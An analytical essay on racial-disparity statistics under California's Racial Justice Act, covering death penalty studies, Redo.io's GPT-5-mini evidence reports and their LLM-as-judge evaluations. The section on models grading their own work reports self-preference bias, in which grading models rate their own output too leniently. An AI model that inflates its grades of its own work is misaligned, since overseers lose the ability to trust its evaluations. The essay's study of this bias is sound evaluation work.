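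In late October 2026, six experts testified for the defence in what the ACLU calls California's first evidentiary hearing in a capital case under the state's Racial Justice Act. According to the ACLU's announcement, prosecutors under District Attorney Mike Hestrin sought the death penalty against Black and Latino defendants at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The ACLU also reports that the odds of a death notice were 7.31 times as high for Black defendants, and 3.86 times as high for Latino defendants, as for white defendants.

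These figures are hard to reconcile. A doubled rate would match even an odds ratio of 3.86 only if about a third of the white defendants had faced a death notice. The odds ratios probably come from regressions with controls, or from a different set of cases. The announcement omits the counts, the controls and the prosecution's response, so it is better evidence of what the defence argued than of the size of the disparity.

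### The statewide petition

In April 2024, the Office of the State Public Defender, several civil rights groups and the lawyer Eva Paterson asked the California Supreme Court to end the death penalty statewide. Their case, *Office of the State Public Defender v. Bonta*, relies on the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection instead of the Racial Justice Act, so they do not have to prove a pattern in each defendant's county. Avi Frey of the ACLU of Northern California told the Washington Post that most people on death row lack lawyers able to bring claims under the Act, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

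The petition from the Office of the State Public Defender (2024) cites 15 studies by 13 researchers. Four cover the state and 11 cover individual counties. The petitioners argue that the studies' consistency shows their accuracy. But Petersen is the sole author of seven of the reports in the exhibits, and several use the same kinds of state homicide data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 15 independent studies would be.

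Riverside's prosecutors called the research "outdated, irrelevant and inaccurate" and argued that prisoners should bring individual claims under the Act. Hestrin said in a statement from the Riverside County DA's Office that his office bases its decisions on the facts and evidence of each case, not race. Attorney General Rob Bonta, the official defendant, at first called the evidence "profoundly disturbing" but pointed out that nobody had tested it in an adversarial process, according to Horvitz & Levy. In 2026, the state Supreme Court unanimously ordered him to show why it should not declare the death penalty unconstitutional, the ACLU of Northern California reports. The court sent the case to Sacramento County Superior Court for hearings.

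### Where the figures 8.7 and 6.2 come from

According to the petition, being Black makes a death sentence up to 8.7 times more likely, and being Latino up to 6.2 times, in each case compared with all other defendants. Both figures come from the petition's first exhibit, a study by Catherine Grosso, Jeffrey Fagan and Michael Laurence. Baldus, Woodworth and Richard Newell had designed the study and created its database.

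The researchers started with 27,453 people convicted in California of murder or voluntary manslaughter for killings between 1978 and mid-2002. They sampled 1,900 of them and used probation reports, with court records where necessary, to decide whether the facts of each killing would have allowed a death sentence under 2008 law. The sample contained 1,226 such cases, 60 of which had ended in a death sentence. The figures 8.7 and 6.2 are odds ratios for these death-eligible cases.

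The team ran two main models. One controlled for the special circumstances that best predicted a death sentence. The other used a six-level scale of the defendant's culpability, from which the researchers had removed the influence of race. The table shows the odds ratios for a death sentence, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Controlling for special circumstances | Controlling for culpability |
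|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 8.7 (2.5 to 30.5) | 4.6 (1.7 to 12.4) |
| Latino defendant | 6.2 (1.8 to 21.9) | 3.2 (1.03 to 9.8) |
| At least one white victim | 8.8 (2.3 to 33.4) | 2.8 (1.1 to 7.0) |

The petition's "up to" figures are the higher of each pair. Like the Georgia figure, they overstate the difference in likelihood except in cases where the risk of a death sentence is low, and most death sentences come from the gravest cases, where the risk is higher. If a comparable defendant had a 30% chance of a death sentence, an odds ratio of 8.7 would imply a 79% chance, which is 2.6 times as high.

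The petition and the study's own text also misdescribe the comparison group. The model has separate terms for Black and Latino defendants, so it compares each group with defendants who are neither, most of whom are white. When the researchers compared Black defendants with all other defendants, including Latino ones, the odds ratio was 2.8. When they compared Latino defendants with all others, it was 1.5 and not statistically significant.

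Before any controls, 6% of Black defendants and 3% of all others received death sentences, a difference that was not statistically significant. The raw rate was 4% for Latino defendants and 5% for everyone else. The finding for Latino defendants therefore depends almost entirely on the controls, so the model needs to be sound.

The model that produced the 8.7 may be unreliable, because it also estimates that killing several people multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 1,187, with an interval from 14 to about 99,000. With only 60 death sentences, the model appears to separate the effects of its factors poorly. One likely reason is that it controls for each defendant's chance of facing a special circumstance, which the researchers calculated from many of the same facts, including the victim's race. The culpability model has less of this overlap, so its estimates are more believable. The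 Legal Defense Fund, one of the groups behind the case, used similar figures in a news release that Death Penalty Focus quotes: "about five times" for Black defendants and "at least three times" for Latino defendants. The release still treats odds as likelihoods, but its figures are safer than the petition's.

The study also separated prosecutors' decisions from juries' decisions. It found no significant effect of the defendant's race on whether prosecutors charged a special circumstance, although the odds were 1.6 to 2.3 times as high when a victim was white. Among defendants who faced a special circumstance, the odds of a death sentence from the jury were 4.4 to 5.7 times as high for Black defendants and 3.7 to 5.0 times as high for Latino defendants. The study would therefore be of little help to a Black defendant bringing a charging claim under the Act, who would need county evidence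 such as Petersen's.

### The attorney general's brief

On December 3, 2026, Bonta told the Sacramento court that California's death penalty, as the state now administers it, violates the state constitution. He asked the court to strike down the current death penalty laws and bar new capital prosecutions. Crystal Yang, an economist he hired to review the studies, concluded that they offer credible evidence that the races of victims and defendants are associated with death penalty outcomes, according to Inquisitr's *California AG Rob Bonta files brief to strike down state's death penalty* (2026).

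Bonta relied on the constitution's ban on cruel or unusual punishment, not on equal protection, and argued that "a significant risk" of racial bias is enough to stop an execution. He did not claim to have proved discrimination. A court could accept his argument without deciding whether the studies would prove a violation of the Racial Justice Act.

Bonta's office emphasised that the odds of a death sentence were two to nearly nine times as high when a victim was white. Urell (2026) repeats this range in *AG Concludes Racial Bias in the Death Penalty Violates California Constitution* and adds the figures 8.7 and 6.2. Urell attributes both figures to the studies and says they apply to people who committed "the same acts". The researchers compared people with similar recorded characteristics, which is a much looser standard.

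The district attorneys of Riverside and San Bernardino counties oppose the petition, and the court has not yet ruled. Their objection that the research is outdated may soon become stronger. About three-quarters of the people on death row in January 2024 committed their crimes during the years that Grosso and her colleagues studied, so the data were relevant to them. But Governor Newsom plans to commute all 548 remaining death sentences. If he does, the case will mostly concern future prosecutions, for which data ending in 2002 are a weak guide. Petersen's statewide studies, which cover cases up to 2018 and 2019, would then matter more.

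### Reading files and searching prison records

Grosso and her colleagues began with data from the state prison system, which also supplies data to Redo.io. They then read files to add information that a quick search of prison records would miss.

The prison data record the crime of conviction, which often depends on a plea bargain. Comparing only people convicted of first-degree murder would have left out about half of those whose crimes qualified for the death penalty, because they were convicted of second-degree murder or manslaughter. Reading the probation reports let the researchers include people who might have faced a special circumstance but did not.

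The researchers also had to find the race or ethnicity of most victims, because their original sources gave it in only a third of the cases. Research assistants requested court documents to get the victims' names, and the team then looked up the victims in state death records. This left the victim's race or ethnicity missing in 5.5% of cases. Without that work, they could not have studied victims' race, which had the largest effect in Georgia and a substantial one in California.

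Reading files has its own weaknesses. Probation officers may describe a killing differently once they know what the prosecutor charged, and coders must interpret ambiguous facts. The work is also slow and expensive, so samples stay small and confidence intervals wide. Baldus, who designed the California study, died in 2011, more than a decade before the report in the petition.

Few defendants outside capital cases could pay for such a study, but a lawyer can combine the two methods. A search of prison records takes minutes and could identify a county and an offence with an apparent disparity in sentences. The defence could then request a random sample of the case files, including cases that ended in lesser convictions, and have people read them. In Riverside, the defence had only the 113 reports the prosecution produced. A random sample of the same size would still have been small, but it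 would have represented the county's murder cases better.

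## Testing language models that write up the statistics

Redo.io calculates the three disparity measures with ordinary code, not a language model. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then turns the results into an evidence report, which a lawyer has to review before filing.

Komarla divided the work this way because language models had a poor record with statistics. On QRData, a 2024 benchmark of 411 questions about data, general-purpose models scored 58%. That score is out of date, and a current model can write and run code for calculations this simple. The division still makes sense because anyone can rerun Redo.io's code and get the same numbers.

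The writing may not need a language model. Komarla calculates that fixed templates would have to cover 16,384 cases: 2,048 combinations of 11 yes-or-no features, such as whether a confidence interval includes 1, times eight patterns of agreement between the measures. But a program could assemble the report for any case from 22 sentences, two for each feature, and a few more about how the measures relate. The prose would be duller, but a statistician could check every sentence in advance.

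### What the model receives

Redo.io published its prompts in an online repository, *ai_evals*. For each report, GPT-5-mini receives:

- the names of the two racial groups and the sentencing outcome;
- the three measures, with confidence intervals for the two ratios and a p-value for chi-square;
- the four counts and the total number of cases;
- in some cases, excerpts from research on statistical methods and bias.

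The county and the filters that define the cohort are not on this list, so GPT-5-mini cannot explain why the people in the comparison are similarly situated, which is one of the first things a judge will want to know.

The instructions require a formal report that explains each method, combines the three results into "a singular narrative" and describes gaps in the data. The model must not invent numbers, and it must attribute disparities to systemic factors, never to a racial group's propensity for crime. The summary must state that there is bias, that there is none, or that it is hard to say. The first two options go beyond the evidence, since four counts can't show whether there is bias.

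Some of the prompt's instructions conflict. One tells the model not to repeat numerical results, but a later one tells it to specify and explain them. The prompt also includes an example sentence with a relative risk of 1.8 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 1.7, which is impossible because an estimate has to lie inside its interval.

### The first evaluation

Komarla generated 30 reports for different counties, outcomes, racial groups and controls. People with at least upper-division undergraduate training in statistics graded them from 0 to 1 on nine criteria. GPT-5-mini also graded them, repeating each grade 15 times. Researchers call grading by a language model "LLM-as-a-judge".

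| Criterion | Human graders | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the odds ratio's confidence interval | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Explaining the relative risk's confidence interval | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Discussing sample size (three criteria, one per measure) | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| Comparing the three measures | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Interpreting the p-value | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Describing the data's limitations | 0.94 | 0.75 |
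| Attributing disparities to systemic factors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.71 |

GPT-5-mini often gave the number of cases without explaining whether it was large enough, a serious omission when a few people can reverse a result. But the low scores for sample size also reflect the grading instructions. To earn full marks, a report had to mention that an analysis needs at least 15 cases, but the writing instructions didn't mention this minimum.

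The confidence interval scores have a similar problem. In one example, GPT-5-mini correctly explained that an odds ratio was not statistically significant because its interval included 1. The grading model took off a quarter of the marks because the report omitted the interval's endpoints, even though one of the writing instructions prohibited repeating such numbers.

Repeating each grade 15 times measures how consistent the grades are, but not whether they are accurate. GPT-5-mini gave every report an average grade between 0.72 and 0.75 for the data's limitations, so the grade barely depended on what the report contained.

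Matching grades can also hide disagreement. In another published example, a human grader and GPT-5-mini both gave 0.5 for comparing the three measures, but the human described the results as statistically significant and GPT-5-mini as not significant. If they were grading the same report, as the example implies, one of them had misread it.

### What the grades can't establish

The perfect scores for attribution show that GPT-5-mini followed an instruction. It is sensible to forbid the model to call a racial group inherently criminal, but blaming systemic factors is a causal claim that the statistics in the prompt cannot support. If a sentencing gap came entirely from a difference in gun use, a report that attributed it to systemic bias would be wrong and could still score 1.00. A prosecutor who proved the difference in gun use could then use that error to discredit the rest of the report.

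The criteria Komarla describes also include a rule that a well-balanced analysis generally needs at least a 60-40 split between the two groups. Statistics has no such general requirement, and the number of people in the smaller group usually matters more than the balance. If about half of each group receives an outcome, the gap measured in a cohort of 60 Black and 40 white defendants has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 1,000 Black and 100 white defendants, the margin is about 10 points, although the split is 91-9.

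The published grading prompt checks for the 15-case minimum instead of the 60-40 split, but 15 cases are far too few for most comparisons. If nine defendants were Black, six were white and about half of each group received the outcome, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be roughly 50 percentage points.

The human graders did not write any reports to compare with the model's, although Komarla describes the evaluation as comparing the model with statisticians. The evaluation also did not test whether lawyers understood the model's reports, caught their errors or won more hearings with them. Komarla plans a study of how lawyers use the reports, which would be more informative than another round of grading.

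### A sample report with the harm reversed

The paper's sample report compares how often white and Hispanic people received a sentence type called "DSL". The odds ratio is 0.521, the relative risk is 0.69 and the p-value is 0.0005. GPT-5-mini described this as a moderate disparity that "disfavors Hispanic individuals".

It did not give either group's rate, although it had the counts. The two ratios are enough to recover the rates approximately. If the Hispanic rate is h, the white rate is 0.69h, and the odds ratio gives:

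0.521 = 0.69 × (1 − h) ÷ (1 − 0.69h)

Solving this gives a Hispanic rate of about 51% and a white rate of about 35%.

The report also does not explain "DSL". The data dictionary for Redo.io's prison records, in *offenses_data*, defines it as "Determinate Sentence Length", an ordinary fixed term. The other sentence types are second strike, third strike, life with parole, life without parole and condemned (a death sentence). *Felony Offenses and Sentencing Triads in California* also uses the abbreviation for fixed-term sentencing and excludes crimes punishable by life terms or death.

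DSL is therefore normally the mildest of the six types. A second strike also usually leads to a fixed term, but typically a doubled one. About 65% of the white people in the comparison had one of the harsher types, compared with 49% of the Hispanic people. On the most natural reading, the disparity disfavoured white people, and GPT-5-mini got the main conclusion backwards. Sentence type alone doesn't show who served longer, since an ordinary term for a violent crime can exceed a doubled term for theft. But it doesn't support the claim that Hispanic people fared worse.

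A lawyer who filed this report for a Hispanic client would have given the prosecution an easy rebuttal. GPT-5-mini received the code "DSL" without a definition, and none of the nine grading criteria covers whether an outcome is harmful or whether the conclusion is true. The error did not involve arithmetic. Redo.io could prevent this particular error by defining each outcome and ranking its severity in the prompt.

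GPT-5-mini's report also has smaller faults. It treats agreement between the three measures as confirmation, although all three are calculated from the same four counts. It lists prior criminal history as missing, but Redo.io has a table of prior prison terms. It does not mention that the data cover only people sentenced to prison, which is probably their most important limitation.

### Models that grade their own work

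GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded the reports, so it may have favoured its own output, a tendency called self-preference. Komarla acknowledges this risk but points out that GPT-5-mini gave lower grades than people did on most criteria. This does not rule out self-preference, because a model that grades strictly can still grade its own reports less strictly than others. GPT-5-mini gave its own reports an average of 0.71, while people gave them 0.76, but the 0.71 would still be inflated if GPT-5-mini would have given 0.60 to equally good reports by another model.

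A proper test compares how a model treats its own mistakes and other models' mistakes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with tasks that a computer could check, such as whether a program passed a test. For each model, they calculated:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it wrongly passed ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passed

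A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tasks, 97% of GPT-5's grades were correct, but its ratio was about 20, meaning that its few mistakes heavily favoured its own work.

The bias varied greatly by model and task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, and it overestimated its own score by about 4 points out of 100 compared with a panel of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear self-preference there, and one Llama model graded itself more harshly than it graded others. Pombal and colleagues did not test GPT-5-mini, so their results show a risk of bias in Redo.io's evaluation but don't measure the size of any error.

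In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grading model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked it. Hiding which model had written an answer made little difference, and neither did removing the detailed grading criteria.

Even a model that grades only other models' work has biases. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites research showing that models tend to favour longer answers and text that seems familiar to them. According to RAND, models' grades often don't match experts' judgements in specialised fields. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of models from different developers reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

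### The second evaluation

Redo.io's next evaluation used different models for writing and grading. Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, propose a standard record of how a team configured an AI system, how the system scored and what the team decided to do next. They tried this record on the evidence reports.

The researchers first compared 11 configurations of three kinds of model on 18 reports. Anthropic's Opus scored 0.91 to 0.92, its cheaper Sonnet 0.85 to 0.90, and OpenAI's GPT 0.67 to 0.82. This ranking is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which model did the grading. According to the text, GPT graded all 11 configurations, but the results table lists Opus as the grader for the three GPT ones. If the table is right, GPT may have scored lower only because Opus was a stricter grader. If the text is right, GPT gave its own family the lowest grades, which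 is evidence against it strongly favoring its own family in this task.

Komarla and Szymanski chose Opus, which took 55 seconds and cost about 8 cents per report. GPT and three human experts then graded 30 reports:

| Criterion | Human experts | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing sample size | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Comparing the three measures | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Describing the data's limitations | 0.96 | 0.75 |
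| Attributing disparities to systemic factors | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Overall, all nine criteria | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The discussion of sample size improved considerably. The comparison of the measures hardly improved, although Komarla and Szymanski had given it five times the weight of any other criterion when choosing a model. They had changed the writing model, the prompt, the reference material and the grading model since the first evaluation, so nobody can tell which change raised the grades. The new grading model gave the discussion of the data's limitations 0.75 with almost no variation, just as GPT-5-mini had, so this grade probably depends more on the grading instructions than on the reports.

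The human grades are also weak evidence, because the experts' agreement was barely better than chance. Komarla and Szymanski measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.08 overall and negative for two of the three pairs of experts. Alpha can be low even when experts give similar grades, if nearly all the grades are high. But these experts disagreed substantially in their grades for comparing the measures, which had a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

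Komarla and Szymanski attributed the low agreement to ambiguous criteria and decided to revise the system instead of releasing that version. That was the right decision, and publishing it makes the evaluation more credible than the 0.92 alone would. They also acknowledged that they should have set minimum scores in advance. But they reprinted the DSL report as their example without changing its conclusion.

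### Newer tests of statistical reasoning

Researchers have since built harder tests than QRData. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 404 questions across 18 statistical topics and on 30 open-ended problems adapted from professional competitions. The models still had trouble choosing methods, using statistical tools and completing an analysis from start to finish. *StatEval* (2025) includes questions from research articles published in 2024 and 2025, so the answers are less likely to be in the models' training data.

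Choosing a method is also the hard part of a claim under the Racial Justice Act. For example, an analyst has to decide whether to control for an alleged strike. Redo.io leaves this decision to the lawyer, so a better writing model would describe a badly chosen cohort more clearly but would not correct it. A lawyer could ask a current model to criticise the cohort before running the comparison, but Redo.io's evaluations did not test that use.

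Komarla also cites research on statistics questions to support using models as graders. One of these studies, *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026), tested small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50 questions. Human markers gave the best model 4.4 out of 5. The models also graded answers better than older software that measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference solution. But the models had a reference solution for each question, while Redo.io's grading model had only the statistics and a list of criteria. The study is also a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

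### Extracting facts from police reports

In the death penalty studies, people read case files to find facts missing from prison records. A language model could do some of this reading. Researchers have carefully measured a related use, hiding race in police reports. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a report with names, explicit mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a program they developed to do this. Prosecutors in 29 of the state's 58 counties reported using it, on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

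The program converts a report into text, then uses GPT-4.1 first to find the narrative and then to replace the identifying details with placeholders. The program rejects any output that changes too much of the remaining text, which guards against invented facts.

Walia and colleagues tested bc2 on 1,067 documents from a collection of police reports they had assembled through public records requests. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to look for details that bc2 had missed. People also labelled a random sample, and the team used their labels to correct the model's estimate of the error rate. After redaction, an estimated 3.3% of narratives still contained at least one detail that the law requires prosecutors to remove, compared with 98.2% before. Errors found during testing had helped the team cut the failure rate by nearly 80%.

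This is a better test than Redo.io's because each grade concerns a checkable fact, such as whether a name remains. The team also examined whether complying with the law achieves its purpose, and found that a computer could still partly predict the arrested person's race from a report that met the state's requirements. Removing locations and more physical details, as bc2 does, eliminated 43.1% of that remaining signal. A prosecutor who cites race-blind charging to defend against a claim therefore can't assume that whoever read the report had no clues about race.

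bc2's error rate does not apply to finding a gun or an injury in a narrative, which is a different task. Whether errors differ by race also matters for a claim under the Act. Suppose 50 of 100 Black defendants and 50 of 100 white defendants carried a gun, and prosecutors file the heavier charge against 80% of armed defendants and 20% of unarmed ones, whatever their race. If a model misses the gun in 10 of the Black defendants' files, perhaps because one police station submits handwritten reports, it will label 60 Black defendants unarmed, of whom 18 (30%) faced the heavier charge. The rate for unarmed white defendants is 20%, so the model's errors have created a 10-point disparity.

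The correction that Walia and colleagues used could help here. In its simplest form, people read a random sample of the files, and the analyst adds the average difference between their answers and the model's to the model's overall rate. If the model finds guns in 40% of 1,000 files, but in a random sample of 100 it finds them in 41 files and people find them in 47, the corrected rate is 46%. The analyst should do this separately for each racial group and charging outcome, and include the uncertainty from the sample. The correction cannot fix errors in the police officer's account, which may be biased or incomplete.

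Lawyers could also use a model to search trial transcripts for biased language. Suppose 10,000 pages contain 20 biased remarks on separate pages, and a model finds 18 of them but also flags 1% of the other pages. The lawyer would have to read about 118 pages instead of 10,000, and would miss two remarks. That is a good result for a first search, but the lawyer couldn't tell a client that the transcript contains no other biased remarks. Real performance could be worse because a phrase like "wolf in sheep's clothing" contains no racial term, and whether it violates the Act depends on context.

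## Fairness to defendants, prosecutors and victims when claims are automated

Redo.io is free, and Komarla estimates that a lawyer can define a cohort and have a finished report within an hour. Doing the same work by hand takes weeks or months and costs thousands of dollars. The saving matters most to defendants whose lawyers have no research staff, and nearly half of California's counties have no public defender's office.

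### What a claim costs

Prosecutors report much larger sums. The California District Attorneys Association, in an argument against AB 1958 included in the Assembly Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1958 (Kalra)* (2026), says discovery alone costs Contra Costa County's prosecutors at least $81,000 per case. Santa Clara County ran a test and concluded that finding, reviewing and redacting the files for a single case could cost $750,000.

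Redo.io's prison records can't replace the police reports and charging files needed to support a claim about charging. A free analysis may even add to the county's costs, because a lawyer with a table of disparities has a better argument for demanding those files.

The association opposed the bill, and its higher figure of $750,000 per case is hard to accept as typical. The Los Angeles County Public Defender's Office estimated that claims would cost $2.19 million statewide in 2024–25, which would pay for fewer than three such cases. Both figures can be right only if the estimate leaves out most of the prosecutors' work or very few cases cost that much.

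Some of the expense is avoidable. According to *Assembly Bill 1958* (2026), from the Office of Assembly Member Ash Kalra, defence lawyers in the same county have to fight repeatedly for nearly identical data, and some district attorneys say that assembling it will take years. A separate law requires prosecutors to start sending the state Department of Justice more data, including plea offers, in 2027. If counties have the money to comply, later defendants could have less data to fight for.

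### The prosecutors' consultants

Sutton found that at least 15 district attorneys had hired Sicuro Data Analytics. County records show what two of them bought. Sacramento's district attorney, Ho (2023), in *Approve Award Of Contract Agreement To Sicuro Data Analytics, LLC*, asked for $600,000 over three years. The firm would import the office's data, fill in missing entries and then analyse charging in three steps:

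1. Compare defendants of different races who are otherwise identical.
2. Use cases that reached deputies more or less at random to see how a stricter or more lenient deputy affects the outcome.
3. Look for individual cases or deputies far from the office's norm.

This design is stronger than a two-by-two table from prison records because it can include people who never went to prison. Its second step fails if supervisors give the worst cases to particular deputies. The third step could be unfair to prosecutors, because in an office of 100 deputies who all behave alike, about five would fall outside a 95% range by chance. Ho's proposal also included an optional 90-to-120-second video explaining the results.

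Riverside County agreed in October 2025 to pay Sicuro Data Analytics $528,000 a year for two years without seeking competitive bids. The money comes from asset forfeiture, in which the authorities take property because of its link to crime. The District Attorney's Office's *Ratification and Approval of the Professional Services Agreement with Sicuro Data Analytics* (2025) justifies the choice partly on the grounds that the firm owns the code needed to reach and analyse the office's data.

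According to Sutton, a firm used by so many counties could apply the same methods everywhere or tailor each analysis to the office that pays for it. The arrangement may also widen the gap between prosecutors and public defenders, who usually have less money. The ACLU of Northern California (2025) has asked Tulare County's district attorney for its Sicuro contracts and a list of the data its staff can search.

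Prosecutors reply, fairly, that they can't answer statistics without an expert, and in *Windom* they had none. They also complain about funding. In a 2024 City Journal article, Heather Mac Donald points out that the legislature gave the Office of the State Public Defender more than $5 million for these claims in 2023 and gave district attorneys nothing to defend against them.

### Two kinds of error

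If a judge wrongly finds a disparity, a defendant gets a lighter charge or sentence, the victim loses an outcome that may have been just, and the county's prosecutors are unfairly labeled biased. If an analysis wrongly shows no disparity, someone may serve years in prison that a person of another race would not have.

A missed disparity is much harder to discover than a falsely reported one. Prosecutors have good reason to challenge a report that finds a disparity, but usually only the lawyer who ran the analysis sees a report that finds none. Software that tends to miss disparities could therefore do so for years without anyone noticing.

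Statistical tests are more likely to miss a real disparity when the affected group is small. Suppose prosecutors file the heavier charge against 60% of Pacific Islander defendants and 40% of white defendants, and the county has thousands of white defendants. A test at the usual 5% level would miss this disparity about 42% of the time with 30 Pacific Islander defendants, and about 83% of the time with ten. A report on such a county should state that there are too few cases to tell whether a disparity exists.

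Prisoners without lawyers are the least able to spot either error. They can now get a lawyer by pleading a plausible allegation. CURB's *Community Victory! The Racial Justice Act* (2025), an announcement from a coalition that supported the change, calls this a low threshold. A relative could run Redo.io for a prisoner, but a result of "no bias" might persuade the prisoner not to file.

A false alarm can hurt the prisoner too. California courts generally refuse to hear repeated habeas petitions. The CDAA (2020), in a memo opposing an early version of the Act, describes an exception for a first claim of racial bias and for new evidence that the prisoner could not have found earlier. The legislature kept that exception, but a prisoner whose first petition failed because of a badly chosen cohort might not qualify, because he would have had the same records all along.

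How much each error matters also depends on the stage. A judge who wrongly grants discovery costs the county money, perhaps a lot, but wrongly refusing it may end a valid claim. At the final hearing, a mistake in either direction changes how long someone spends in prison, so the evidence there should be much stronger.

### Searching until something turns up

A defence lawyer using Redo.io can keep redefining the cohort until a racial gap appears by chance, and prosecutors who hire a consultant by the hour can just as freely redefine it until the gap disappears.

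Mac Donald reports that, after the *Windom* ruling, a Contra Costa prosecutor commissioned a study that found no racial difference once it accounted for how heinous the killings were. The district attorney's office never released the study, which Mac Donald says measured heinousness by the special circumstances in each case. Prosecutors choose which special circumstances to allege, so this control could have hidden the disparity in dispute. Nobody outside the office can check whether it did without seeing the study.

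The two sides have different duties to disclose such work. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must hand over evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment. The Racial Justice Act also lets defendants request all evidence in the state's possession that is relevant to a possible violation. A consultant's finding of a disparity seems to fit that description. Prosecutors could object that it is work product, material that a lawyer prepares for litigation and can usually keep private. That objection would be weaker if the office also used the analysis for everyday management, as Riverside planned to do.

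Defence lawyers have more freedom over what they disclose. California's criminal discovery statute requires them to disclose reports by experts they intend to call at trial and the test results they intend to offer, but not every unfavourable result. A prosecutor can ask an expert on the witness stand how many cohorts she tried. Software weakens this check because the lawyer can search the cohorts and give the expert only the final one, so the expert could truthfully say she tried only one.

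Defence lawyers would object to a duty to disclose everything, since it could make them supply evidence against their own clients. A narrower rule would avoid most of that problem by requiring disclosure only from lawyers who file a statistical claim, and only of the other cohorts tested for that claim. The same rule should apply to prosecutors who answer with their own statistics. If either side refused to disclose this, the judge could give its figures less weight.

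### Relief for one person from figures about many

Critics of the Act object most strongly to letting a defendant benefit from a pattern in other people's cases. The district attorneys' association argues that a claim based on statistics alone would be disconnected from the defendant's own case. Mac Donald makes the same objection about *Windom*, where nobody compared the defendants' criminal histories or the severity of the killings. She is right that the evidence lacked those comparisons, but she wrongly says that the judge threw out life sentences, since the four men had not yet been convicted.

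Arithmetic gives the critics some support. If race explains the whole of a disparity, the share of people in the disadvantaged group who would otherwise have avoided the harsher outcome is:

share = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

In *Windom*, the relative risk was about 1.16, which implies that about 14% of the Black defendants who faced the special circumstance would have avoided it without the disparity. The relative risk would have to be above 2 for it to be more likely than not that a particular defendant would have avoided the harsher outcome.

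Supporters of the Act reply that this is the wrong test. When prosecutors have a choice, discrimination may be visible only across many cases, and nobody can identify the 14%. If a court demanded individual proof, it would deny relief to all of them, as the US Supreme Court did in *McCleskey*. The California Innocence Coalition, arguing for AB 1958, calls racism intolerable whether it is "intentional, implicit, or institutional". On this view, the state should bear the consequences of the uncertainty because its officials created the disparity.

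That argument is persuasive when the remedy is modest. Removing a special circumstance leaves a murder charge in place, and the defendant gains at most a chance of parole. The argument is less persuasive when a judge has to vacate a conviction that nobody doubts. The Act partly reflects this difference by letting a judge reduce the conviction when the only violation is in charging.

The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which files briefs in support of prosecutors, opposes relief for serious crimes on another ground. Its *California Supreme Court Rejects Automatic Reversal in Racial Justice Act Cases* (2026) argues that the men in the June 2026 death penalty cases are on death row because of the crimes they chose to commit, not because of racial bias. Both can play a part, because a man's crime makes him eligible for the death penalty, but a prosecutor decides which eligible people face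 it. The foundation also reports that the state Supreme Court read the Act's ban on death sentences narrowly, so prosecutors can seek death again at a new penalty trial after a violation.

The district attorneys raise two better points about fairness to prosecutors. Conviction figures depend partly on defendants' choices, since one person may accept a plea offer that another refuses. Once offices record plea offers, analysts can compare those instead of convictions. Prosecutors also can't easily predict which race-neutral reasons a judge will accept. A prosecutor who relied in good faith on a defendant's criminal record may learn only years later that a judge won't accept that reason because biased policing may have influenced the record.

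The association also warns that one defendant's success could allow claims by everyone of the same race, while people of another race would have no such claim. But the Act protects people of every race, including white defendants in a county that charges them more harshly, and each person must still bring their own claim.

### The interests of victims

California's constitution gives victims the right to a hearing on request and to a prompt, final end to the case. The district attorneys' association argues that reopening old cases undermines those rights, especially in poorer communities. Mac Donald notes that Black people in Los Angeles are 17 times as likely as white people to be homicide victims, which means that many of the people affected by reopened cases are themselves Black. A retrial could fail simply because witnesses to an old killing have died or forgotten what they saw.

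These are strong reasons to avoid retrials where a smaller remedy is available, but weaker reasons to reject statistical claims altogether. A hearing on charging data usually needs no testimony from victims, and a judge can shorten a sentence without calling the original witnesses. But a victim may have relied on that sentence, and would find it hard to accept that the sentence rested partly on a flawed table.

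Victims can also suffer from the disparity itself. If a county punishes killers of white people more severely than killers of Black people, it treats Black victims' deaths as less serious. The Act lets a defendant raise that pattern, but the remedy benefits only those who killed white victims and does nothing directly for the families of Black victims.

### Prisoners' records

The 95,000 people in Redo.io's database didn't agree to appear in it. Public records law allows Komarla to publish their records, but the prison system withheld details such as sex-offender registration and credits for completing rehabilitation programmes. A formal data-sharing agreement would provide more data, but it would restrict sharing and may be impossible for a county without a public defender's office.

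Redo.io scrambles the prison numbers with a secret value. California has fewer than ten million possible prison numbers, so anyone who learned the secret could scramble them all in seconds and look for matches. A more likely risk is that someone could identify a person without the secret, by comparing Redo.io's tables with the prison system's public search site. The site lists people by name with their county, prison and parole dates, and the tables include similar details. In a small county, these details could be enough to identify one person and link their name to their race and full list of prison terms. Much of this information is already public, but in separate places.

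GPT-5-mini received only counts and statistics, which is a sensible limit. It is riskier for lawyers to give a language model whole police reports, because these name victims and witnesses. Judges could bar lawyers from uploading such files to a commercial service that keeps them.

Prosecutors' data can also be used for new purposes. Sacramento's contract allowed for a public map showing racial composition and types of crime by neighbourhood. Riverside County assembled its data to detect racial disparities, but officials also planned to use the cleaned data to judge which enforcement strategies work. If police then patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, the data could help to produce new disparities.

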